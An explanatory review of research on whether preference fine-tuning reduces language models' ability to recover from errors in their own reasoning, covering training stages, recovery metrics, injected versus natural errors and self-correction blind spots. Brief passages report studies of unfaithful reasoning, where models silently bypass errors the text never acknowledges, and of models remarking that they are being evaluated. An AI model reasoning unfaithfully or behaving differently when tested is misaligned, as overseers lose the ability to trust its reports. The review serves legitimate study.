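# Does preference fine-tuning reduce a language model's ability to recover from its own mistakes?

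## What recovery means, how it is measured and how models are trained

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Most such models cannot delete what they have written, so a wrong number in the middle of an answer stays there and becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The rest of the answer may build on the wrong number, but sometimes the model recovers, meaning that it reaches a correct result anyway.

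Nearly every assistant in wide use first learns to predict text and then goes through further training that includes preference fine-tuning. In preference fine-tuning, a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better of two answers, and the assistant learns to produce answers that judges prefer. This may weaken recovery, because judges tend to pick answers that read well, and an answer that stops to correct itself may not. Other stages of training could cause the same weakness, so their effects have to be separated from those of preference fine-tuning.

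Take a small problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, sells 50 rolls and packs the rest in bags of two. How many bags does the baker fill? A model begins:

1. Six trays of 14 rolls make 84 rolls.
2. After the sale, 84 − 50 = 44 rolls remain.

Step two is wrong, since 34 rolls remain. The answer can now go on in three ways:

- It carries the error on: "44 ÷ 2 = 22, so 22 bags."
- It corrects the error openly: "Wait, 84 − 50 is 34. Then 34 ÷ 2 = 17, so 17 bags."
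- It bypasses the error silently: "34 ÷ 2 = 17, so 17 bags."

Both answers that end in 17 are recoveries. The open correction is also an example of backtracking, which means abandoning a step already taken and continuing from an earlier point. Revision is broader and covers any change to a step or answer already given, whether or not it is an improvement. If step two had correctly given 34 and the model had then changed it to 44, that would be a wrongful revision. A model that revises often may therefore still be poor at recovery.

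Silent recovery is possible because the original problem is still in the model's input and nothing forces the next step to use the number just written. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) found that open and silent recoveries respond to different things. They took word problems that three chat models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B Chat) had solved correctly, altered one number in a step the answer depended on, and let the same model continue. All three recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made slightly fewer open corrections and many more silent ones. A single recovery rate can hide this difference, and a study that only counts words like "wait" will miss the silent recoveries.

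It is less clear how often silent recovery happens when nobody has tampered with the text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for it in reasoning that models had written themselves. The only cases found probably came from questions in the models' training data, where a remembered answer can make the written steps irrelevant. But when Yee and colleagues examined a sample of natural errors, they saw behaviour like that in their main experiment.

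### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Recovery includes noticing that something is wrong, locating the faulty step and repairing it, and training can change each of these abilities separately. A model notices a problem, in this sense, when its text indicates one. Noticing depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Avoiding the error in the first place also raises overall accuracy, but it is not recovery.

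In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could correct them. They used 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or doing multi-step arithmetic. Each solution was labelled with its first wrong step, if it had one. The researchers asked five models of the time to name that step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.87% of the time. The labels for four of the five tasks came from people without special expertise, who agreed with one another almost perfectly.

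In the repair test, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model went back to the text just before the wrong step, generated up to eight new versions of that step until one differed from the original, and then finished the solution. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Going back to a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the mistake's location helped beyond giving the model a second try.

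The result is now mostly of historical interest as evidence of what models can do, since later models trained to reason at length routinely look for mistakes in their own text. The distinction between finding mistakes and repairing them has lasted. The procedure removed the wrong step before PaLM 2 tried again, which limits how far the repair figures apply to ordinary use, where the wrong step stays in the text and the model has to recover while continuing from it.

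The procedure also made some correct answers wrong, up to 11% of them on one task. Tyen and colleagues calculated how this would affect models of different accuracy. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, the same rates of fixing and spoiling answers would raise a model from 50% to 68.6% correct but lower another from 99% to 92.8%. The exact figures are uncertain because the spoiling rate comes from only 45 originally correct solutions. But at any fixed rates, a more accurate model benefits less, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

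### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Any training after pretraining is called post-training.

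The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the answer so far, as in pretraining. If the example answers contain no mistakes, the model doesn't practise continuing after one during SFT.

Preference fine-tuning follows. The data are prompts with two answers each and a label saying which one the judge preferred. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The scores have to fit the labels, and the link between them is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$:

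$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward higher scores. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only a rough stand-in for what people want and the language model would drift into whatever text exploits its flaws. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the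 objective for the new model $\pi$ as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the training set $D$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

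This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $\beta$ and rearranging turns the objective into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best $\pi$ is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

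$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

A made-up example shows how strong that factor can be. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers to some prompt contain an open correction and 90% read smoothly, and judges prefer the smooth answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of answers with a correction falls from 10% to about 1.5%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it falls to about one in 200,000, so even a mild preference can nearly eliminate corrections. Nothing in the objective itself works against recovery, because the same arithmetic would make corrections more common if the judges preferred them. The reweighting can also leave fewer plausible continuations at each step, a number researchers track as the branching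 factor.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula to express an answer's reward in terms of how much the answer's probability has risen relative to the starting model. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt, and trains the language model directly to increase the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

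RLHF and standard DPO differ in who writes the training answers, which matters for recovery. In RLHF, the model being trained writes the answers that the reward model scores, so they include its own mistakes. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs of answers, which other models may have written. Lambert mentions that for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers.

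Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes after that. It is used for tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with tests. The model writes several answers to each question, receives a reward for each one that passes, and becomes more likely to write answers like those. The reward depends on the final result and not on how well the text is written, so a text that makes an error, repairs it and ends correctly receives full reward. Many developers of reasoning models (models trained to write a long reasoning text before they answer) also drop the KL penalty at this stage, according to Lambert, which lets the model move further from where it started.

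Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model, here usually long reasoning texts. It can prepare a model for RLVR or, for smaller models, replace it. A known weakness is that the student learns from the teacher's text but then has to continue its own. After one unusual token, the student is continuing a text unlike those in its training data, so a further error is more likely. In a simplified theory of imitation learning, the total error can grow with the square of the text's length. If the teacher instead gives feedback on text the student wrote, which is called on-policy distillation, the total error can grow only in proportion to the length. Lambert treats these bounds as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. On-policy distillation has become common, and it gives the student practice with its own mistakes.

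Developers combine these stages in different ways. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with SFT and then RLHF. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek R1 had a first round of SFT, a long RLVR stage, another round of SFT and a final stage that combined rewards for checked answers with preference rewards. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models separately and distil them into one. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of every stage. To isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, researchers need to compare the model just before and just after that stage.

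### Two measures of recovery

Most experiments on recovery give the model the beginning of an answer, called a prefix, and let it continue. The most direct measure is accuracy after an error, which is the share of problems on which the model's final answer is correct even though the prefix contains a mistake. The corruption penalty is accuracy after a clean prefix minus accuracy after a corrupted one.

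The two can point in opposite directions. Imagine two models, each with 100 problems:

| | Solved after clean prefixes | Solved after corrupted prefixes | Corruption penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 30 | 50 points |
| Model B | 95 | 35 | 60 points |

Model B recovers more often than A, but it has the larger penalty because it improved even more on the clean prefixes. If A is a model before preference fine-tuning and B is the same model afterwards, one researcher can report that the training helped recovery and another that it made the model more fragile, from the same data. A ratio doesn't settle the disagreement, because the error removes 62.5% of A's successes and 63.2% of B's, which is practically a tie. Accuracy after an error is the first figure to look at when asking whether an ability shrank, so a study that reports only the penalty is incomplete. The penalty measures how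 much a mistake lowers accuracy, which matters to someone deciding how far to trust a long answer.

Both measures depend on how the experiment is set up. The error must be one that would spoil the final answer if left uncorrected, because otherwise a correct answer doesn't show that the model recovered. Yee and colleagues checked this by hand for each number they altered. The clean and corrupted prefixes must also be identical apart from the error. *TIPS* (2026) did this with diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over several passes. It started from answers that had passed a check, replaced one, two, four or eight visible tokens with random ones, and compared each continuation with one from an untouched copy of the same partial text. Accuracy fell in every corrupted condition. The damage also spread to tokens that had not been replaced, which came out differently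 more often.

A clean prefix also supplies correct steps, so accuracy after it can be higher than when the model starts from the question alone. This accuracy from scratch is a useful third figure for comparison. A model that could disregard a bad prefix entirely would do about as well as it does from scratch, so any shortfall is harm done by the prefix.

### Injected errors and a model's own errors

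In the experiments with altered numbers or tokens, the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves. These injected errors are convenient because researchers can give every model the same mistake at a known place. However, they behave differently from a model's own errors, which are the ones that matter in use.

One way to study recovery is to have a model continue from different points in a failed answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports doing this with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils. The experimenters cut each failed reasoning text at ten evenly spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the examples shown, the success rate was high from early cuts, dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. Success from an early cut may not be a recovery, because the cut may come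 before the decisive mistake. The later cuts are better evidence about recovery, and they show that the model seldom reached the right answer once the text had gone far enough wrong.

A model's own errors are plausibly harder to recover from than injected ones. A model makes an error where its probabilities favour the wrong step, and the same parameters are then used to check that step. An injected error is often something the model would be unlikely to write, so it is easier to detect.

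In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared how well models correct injected errors and errors made by a model. They trained three small models to announce and fix injected errors in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. (The researchers call the starting models "base models", a common but misleading usage, since all three had already been post-trained.) They then cut each test solution right after its first error and checked separately whether the next step announced a mistake and whether the step after that was correct. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 announced 94% of injected errors but only 8% of errors a model had made itself. In multiplication, gemma-3 announced 83% and 20%, respectively. Qwen2.5 announced 78% of the model-made errors in multiplication but fixed only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the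 injected errors.

In the multiplication experiments, injected and model-made errors differed in the context in which they arose, and unfamiliar kinds of error do not explain the results. When the researchers drew 10,000 injected errors for each of 100 faulty solutions, the exact mistake the model had made was among them at least 95% of the time. The model-made errors came from another model, trained from the same starting model on clean solutions only, so they were close but not identical to the tested model's own errors. Its own errors could be even harder to recover from.

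Injected errors are worth testing as well as a model's own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, argues for injection because a model that leaves its own error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to see the mistake, or may have the knowledge and not apply it. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if the user had written them. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8%, so they had the knowledge to see at least those errors, but the remaining failures could have either cause. Using injected errors that the model can demonstrably correct rules out lack of knowledge as the cause.

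Recovery rates on a model's own errors are also hard to compare before and after training. If training removes the easy mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to recover from, so the recovery rate can fall even if the model is no worse at recovering. Injected errors keep the test the same for both models, but they may be mistakes that neither model would make. A convincing case that preference fine-tuning harms recovery would need tests with both kinds of error.

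It would also have to distinguish between two possibilities. Preference fine-tuning may destroy the ability to recover, so that the model can no longer repair errors that its starting model could. Or it may leave the ability in place but make the model less likely to use it. The formula for the ideal solution favours the second possibility, because exp(reward/β) is never zero, so an answer that contains a repair can become extremely rare but cannot disappear. Actual training only approximates that solution, and it changes parameters that many abilities share, so the model could still lose the ability.

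Experiments can distinguish a lost ability to correct errors from an unused one. If the model corrects errors again after a small change in how they are presented, such as showing it the same error as the user's text, it had the ability but wasn't using it. Tsui's "blind spot" is based on this comparison. If accuracy after an error stays below the starting model's however the error is presented, the case for a real loss is much stronger.

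## Recovery in base models and at successive training stages

Preference fine-tuning can only weaken an ability that a model had beforehand, so it matters how well models recover before any post-training. Pretraining text contains many examples of people changing their minds, in forum threads and in worked solutions with a false start, but far more passages in which later sentences agree with earlier ones, even when the earlier ones are wrong. A base model continuing a faulty solution could therefore either correct the error or build on it.

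### Corrupted reasoning during pretraining

The broadest test is in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by researchers at the company Essential AI. They used 40 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the pretraining of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had been trained on between 38 billion and 6 trillion tokens. None had been post-trained.

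Each checkpoint was given a question, reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the word "Wait,", and then continued the text. In one condition, the researchers injected the errors. For GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, they had the chat model DeepSeek-V3 turn each correct solution into a short program, alter it in one of seven ways, and translate it back into prose. Some alterations changed a starting quantity or an operation, and others dropped a step or added a needless one. The researchers discarded cases where the final answer stayed the same. They built five more datasets from a cleaned-up GSM8K, two kinds of question about short Python functions, the puzzle collection BIG-Bench Hard, and trivia questions paired with a misleading passage. In the other condition, the faulty reasoning was the checkpoint's own failed attempt.

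One of the word problems involves a $400 radiator bought at 80% off and a mechanic who works three hours at $50 an hour. The corrupted solution correctly calculates $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but then gives the total as $80. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint about a tenth of the way through pretraining generated a continuation that rejected 80, identified the mechanic's charge as missing, and reached 230. The checkpoint did recover from the error, but the correction was easy because every number it needed was already in the text.

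In 231 of the 240 pairs of a checkpoint and a dataset, the checkpoint recovered from at least one injected error, and in 154 it recovered from at least one of its own. This criterion is very weak, because one correct answer across GSM8K's 9,070 corrupted solutions is enough to meet it. The researchers also count every correct answer as reflection, whether or not the text mentions a mistake, so lucky guesses count too. In BIG-Bench Hard, 23 of the 27 puzzle types are multiple choice and seven of those have only two options, so a model that merely switches its answer after "Wait," will often be right.

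The trend over pretraining is more informative. The table shows how many of the 40 checkpoints succeeded at least once and how closely accuracy correlated with the logarithm of pretraining compute. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight line.

| Dataset | Checkpoints with a success, injected errors | Checkpoints with a success, own errors | Correlation, injected errors | Correlation, own errors |
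|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Python, predict the input | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Python, predict the output | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (cleaned up) | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The average correlation of 0.76 in the paper's summary is for injected errors only. For the checkpoints' own errors, the average is 0.36. Correlations also don't measure how high accuracy got, and the paper shows the accuracies only as plotted curves.

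The test of recovery from the models' own errors was unusually hard. To compare checkpoints on the same questions, the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, which left 50 to 140 questions for each of the two arithmetic datasets. Many of the remaining questions were probably too hard for the models. A model that doesn't know the answer to a trivia question, for example, can't correct its mistake by rechecking, so the low figures reflect missing knowledge as well as poor recovery.

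Even on these questions, the checkpoints became steadily more likely to object to their own answers. The correlation between computation and the rate of open objections averaged 0.72, almost the same as for injected errors. The ability to find fault seems to develop before the ability to repair it, and the researchers interpret their results on one of the Python tasks the same way. But every answer in the test was wrong, so any objection looked like a detected error. One checkpoint had computed that a mixture of drinks contained 14.67 litres of water, then objected that 14.67 is not a whole number and proposed rounding up to 15. The correct answer is 15, but the objection was invalid because litres don't have to be whole numbers. Without a matching set of correct solutions, the experiment cannot distinguish noticing an error from a habit of objecting after "Wait,", and it cannot measure how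 often a model wrongly revises a correct answer.

### Recovery without a hint

People using a model don't normally add "Wait," to its answers. On GSM8K-Platinum the researchers therefore also ran the test with no added word, and with the stronger hint "Wait, I made a mistake". With nothing added, accuracy still rose over pretraining, through silent recovery. The stronger hint raised it a good deal further. Results with "Wait," alone fell between the two and fitted a simple mixture:

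$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of continuations that openly acknowledge an error after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}}$ is accuracy after the stronger hint, and $\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$ is the rate of silent recovery with no hint. For example, a checkpoint that recovers silently 20% of the time, reaches 60% when told there is a mistake, and acknowledges an error in half its continuations after "Wait," would score 40% with that prompt. On this dataset, $e$ grew from roughly 10% to 60% over pretraining. Once a checkpoint acknowledged an error, it did about as well as when the text stated that there was one, so a large part of the difficulty was noticing the error.

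Base models can recover from an error, but by default they tend to continue it. With no hint given, the researchers also compared the probabilities each checkpoint assigned to two endings of the same corrupted solution: the wrong answer that followed from it and the right answer that contradicted it. The wrong answer was consistently more probable. The gap narrowed as pretraining went on and nearly vanished for some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but it never reversed.

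Base models also very rarely reflect openly unless something prompts them to. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, gave the 500 competition problems of MATH500 to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, and to a reasoning model that they describe as its distilled descendant. The base model reconsidered an earlier step in about 0.6% of its answers, while the reasoning model did so in nearly all. When the researchers cut off the reasoning model's texts just before the word "wait" and had the base model continue them, it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

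These figures measure how often reflection appears, whether or not it corrects an error. Reasoning models often write "wait" and then confirm a step that was already right. The rise to 18.6% may also be partly due to style, since a base model tends to continue a text in the style it began in, and these texts began in the style of a reasoning model.

Better evidence of an unused ability comes from changing the model's internal state. Zhu and colleagues took the model's average internal activity just before a reflection, subtracted its average activity at similar points without one, and strengthened this difference while the model wrote. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 56.8% without further training, while adding "wait" to its answers raised it only to 46.0%. The intervention also made the model write about twice as much text, so some of the gain may come from longer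 working rather than repaired mistakes.

If base models almost never correct themselves openly, as the 0.6% figure suggests, judges have little open correction to penalise during preference fine-tuning unless an earlier stage of training introduces it. Any loss relative to the base model would then have to appear mainly in silent recovery, or in how readily the model responds to a hint that something is wrong.

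### Following one model through post-training

No published study appears to have run the obvious experiment, which is to give the same faulty solutions to a base model and to its checkpoints after SFT, preference fine-tuning and RLVR. Existing comparisons either cover a different stage or combine several, which limits any conclusion about whether preference fine-tuning harms recovery.

The models needed to compare recovery across training stages are public. An appendix to *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for OLMo 2 in four sizes, for OLMo 3, and for Tülu 3, which starts from a Llama base model. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* used such checkpoints to measure how often models remark that they are being tested, from pretraining through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Two of the models shared a base model and training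 data at every stage, but one had about three more weeks of RLVR and made such remarks roughly twice as often. A test of recovery could follow the same design.

SFT is also a plausible cause of poor recovery, so it is especially important to separate its effect from that of preference fine-tuning. Tsui found that the SFT examples for OLMo 2 contain almost no correction words. Tsui's comparisons cannot separate the two effects, because the "base models" in them are chat models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that had already been through both stages.

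In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied only the RLVR stage, using 13 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, which had already gone through SFT and DPO. They injected arithmetic errors into correct GSM8K solutions and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect them. The probe's score is how often it ranks a corrupted case above a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one type of error, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, a spread within the margin of error. Results for two other types were equally flat. Meanwhile, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

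RLVR therefore seems to have left this model's internal error signal largely unchanged. That fits the idea that post-training affects whether a model uses an ability more than whether it has it. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and Bangera and Gupta do not report whether the model repaired its errors more often. Their earliest checkpoint also comes 200 steps into the training, so they would have missed any earlier change. Above all, they did not examine SFT or DPO, either of which could have weakened or strengthened the signal.

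Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) compared base models with finished chat models in *Decoding-Level Taboo*. They forced each model off its preferred wording by blocking the most probable token whenever a new word was about to begin. They then counted how many GSM8K problems the model could still solve, out of those it normally solved. The prompts for both versions of each model began with the same two worked examples.

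| Model | Still solved, base model | Still solved, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |

In three of the four families, the post-trained models did much better than the base models, even though blocking their most likely word pushed them further from what they would normally write. This is evidence against the idea that post-training as a whole leaves models unable to recover outside their usual phrasing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not show the gain, but the 70-billion-parameter one did.

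However, blocking a word does not itself introduce an error. The next most probable word may be a good synonym, which leaves the model with nothing to correct. The comparison also combines the effects of SFT, preference fine-tuning and any reinforcement learning, so DPO could have done some harm that the other stages more than made up for. These results are evidence against the general claim that post-training makes models brittle, but they are weak evidence about preference fine-tuning.

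### Why base and chat models are hard to compare

Evaluators show base models several solved examples before the question so that the models continue the pattern. Eight is customary for GSM8K, according to the RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. This choice of prompt can change which model scores higher. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), post-trained models did better on GSM8K when they saw solved examples, but without examples their accuracy was 32.7% lower than the base model's for Llama 3 70B and 31.2% lower for Kimi K2. The researchers also generated answers differently, searching over several possible openings for the base models and drawing repeated random samples from the post-trained ones.

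Solved examples complicate a test of recovery because flawless ones suggest to a base model that solutions in the document don't contain corrections, while even one example with a correction suggests that they do. A chat model has its own habits from training and may depend less on the examples. Kamijo and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, which removes one difference, but that prompt may still suit one model better than the other.

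The comparison also depends on the task. For two families of coding models, *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports that the base models solved more problems that their post-trained versions missed when the task was to fill a gap in existing code, but that the post-trained versions had the advantage when the task was to complete a program. Continuing a half-finished solution is close to what a base model does in pretraining, whereas a chat model normally begins its own answer. Comparing them on a blind-spot test is also difficult because the test marks the error as written by either the user or the model, a distinction base models have not been trained on.

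When a model stops writing also affects its score. A chat model that ends its answer right after a mistake cannot recover, while a base model may finish the problem and then invent another one. Kamijo and colleagues saw such invented questions mislead an AI judge on a multiple-choice test. Scoring by the last number in the text, as the Essential AI researchers did for arithmetic, could mark a successful recovery as wrong if the model went on to another problem. A fair comparison would give every model the same opportunity to continue and score the first complete answer.

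Better general skill can also raise recovery rates. If post-training makes a model better at arithmetic, it will solve more problems after a faulty prefix even if it handles errors no better than before. During pretraining, the later OLMo 2 checkpoints were also better at mathematics overall, which could explain much of their improvement. Measuring accuracy after clean prefixes and from scratch would help separate general skill from error handling, but the Essential AI experiments don't include clean prefixes.

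Finally, a base model may already have learned from chat models. Web text now contains a lot of model-written material, and some developers add model-written solutions to pretraining data. If these include phrases such as "wait, that's wrong", a base model can pick them up before any post-training. The Essential AI researchers were surprised to find so much open reflection in OLMo 2 because they regard its pretraining data as ordinary web text. Qwen's developers do not publish their data, so it is harder to say where the rare reflections in its base models come from. Newer base models, trained after reasoning models became common, may have been exposed to trained self-correction during pretraining.

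### A lost ability or a change of style

Even if the missing experiment showed that accuracy after an error fell from one checkpoint to the next, the ability to recover might still be intact, because training can make a model write in a style in which it reasons badly.

The effect can be large when SFT uses another model's answers. Researchers trained several chat models on other models' replies to everyday requests and tested them on 200 problems from each of several benchmarks. The models mostly did as well as before on multiple-choice questions and following instructions. Some did much worse on mathematics problems that need long reasoning, although the training had nothing to do with mathematics. Qwen models got worse even after training on answers by the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a weak teacher does not fully explain the drop.

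The models mostly kept their original ability, even though they performed worse after the harmful training. The researchers trained a model on a small number of answers it had written before that training, again to everyday requests. This usually restored its performance in mathematics, though such answers could hardly have retaught it the subject. Starting its solutions with some text from the original model also helped. In another test, the researchers mixed the model's own answers with the other model's answers, labelled by source. Performance fell only when the prompt carried the label for the other model's answers, so the model still had its original ability under the label for its own.

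The recovery was sometimes incomplete. With 64 attempts per problem, the gap between the original and the retrained model narrowed but did not close. When the researchers updated all the parameters instead of training a small add-on, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed partly impaired even after training on its own answers. Reinforcement learning repaired the damage in only some cases.

*ORION* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a model that already reasoned at length. SFT taught it to write in a compressed, symbolic style, usually following a single line of reasoning, and its accuracy fell. RLVR then restored most of the accuracy while the reasoning stayed short.

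None of these experiments measured recovery from errors directly, but they affect how to interpret a drop after preference fine-tuning. Standard DPO often uses other models' answers, so it can also push a model toward an unfamiliar style. That could weaken the model's recovery even if no judge ever penalised a correction. Briefly training the DPO model on answers from its own SFT checkpoint that contain no corrections could test this. If recovery returned, the cause would probably be the borrowed style. Otherwise, the model might have lost the ability or learned specifically to avoid correcting itself.

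## Why chat models leave errors in their own text standing

Many chat models correct a mistake when a user makes it but leave the same mistake in their own answer, even though they are able to correct it. Tsui built a test called Self-Correction Bench to measure this gap, and attributes it to training on example answers that contain almost no corrections.

### The same error in two places

Each test item pairs a question with a wrong answer or a faulty solution. In one condition, the user's message contains both. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a turn of its own that begins with the same faulty text, word for word. In Tsui's example, a model whose turn began by giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1 ended the turn without adding anything. When the user's message gave the same answer, the model replied that the answer was wrong, gave 2, and explained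 how addition works.

A judge model then checks whether the final answer is right. If $A_{\text{own}}$ is the accuracy after errors in the model's own turn and $A_{\text{user}}$ the accuracy after the same errors in the user's message, then:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

One model reached the right answer in 36.3% of cases when the errors were in its own turn and in 55.6% when the same errors were in the user's message. Its blind spot, the relative drop in correct answers, was 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, or about a third. A blind spot of zero would mean that the placement of the errors made no difference.

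Tsui tested 14 open-weight chat models on three datasets:

- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with an answer that is off by one or reversed.
- 1,313 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution.
- 448 harder problems from PRM800K, a collection of solutions by language models, with mistakes that a model really made.

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average accuracies behind it and the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error.

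| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The gap also appeared outside mathematics. Four chat models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on puzzles about logical order and shuffled objects. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4% on the original three datasets. All these models date from 2024 and 2025 and answered without a long reasoning text. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots, where negative means that they did better when the error was in their own turn.

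Moving an error from the model's own turn to a user's message changes its position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. A user's message calls for a reply, so the model can solve the problem again. In its own turn, the model can stop, especially if the faulty text already ends with an answer. This probably explains some odd results on the trivial questions. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4% of the errors there but 25.4% of those in the PRM800K problems, even though it could surely answer questions about the alphabet. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate authorship from position in the conversation, and limits the claim to "conversational role".

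### Errors that the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure was measured on errors that an experimenter placed in the model's turn. Tsui points out that it does not estimate how often chat models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

The ratio can't be used for natural errors because the available collections contain only errors that a model made and left uncorrected, so accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by construction. The share of these errors that models catch in a user's message can still be measured. It was 4.3% to 10.8%, as mentioned earlier, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one of the collections, leaving out the olympiad-level problems raised the share to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

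The two figures have different denominators. The 64.5% is a share of the errors that models can correct when a user makes them, while the 4.3% to 10.8% is a share of all the errors the models had let stand. Still, the second figure limits how much the blind spot can matter in practice for these small models, because presenting the error as the user's did not help in roughly nine cases out of ten. Most of those failures could come from missing knowledge, which would be less common in larger models. Some of the successes may also be lucky second attempts in which the model didn't detect its mistake.

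### How often chat models do recover

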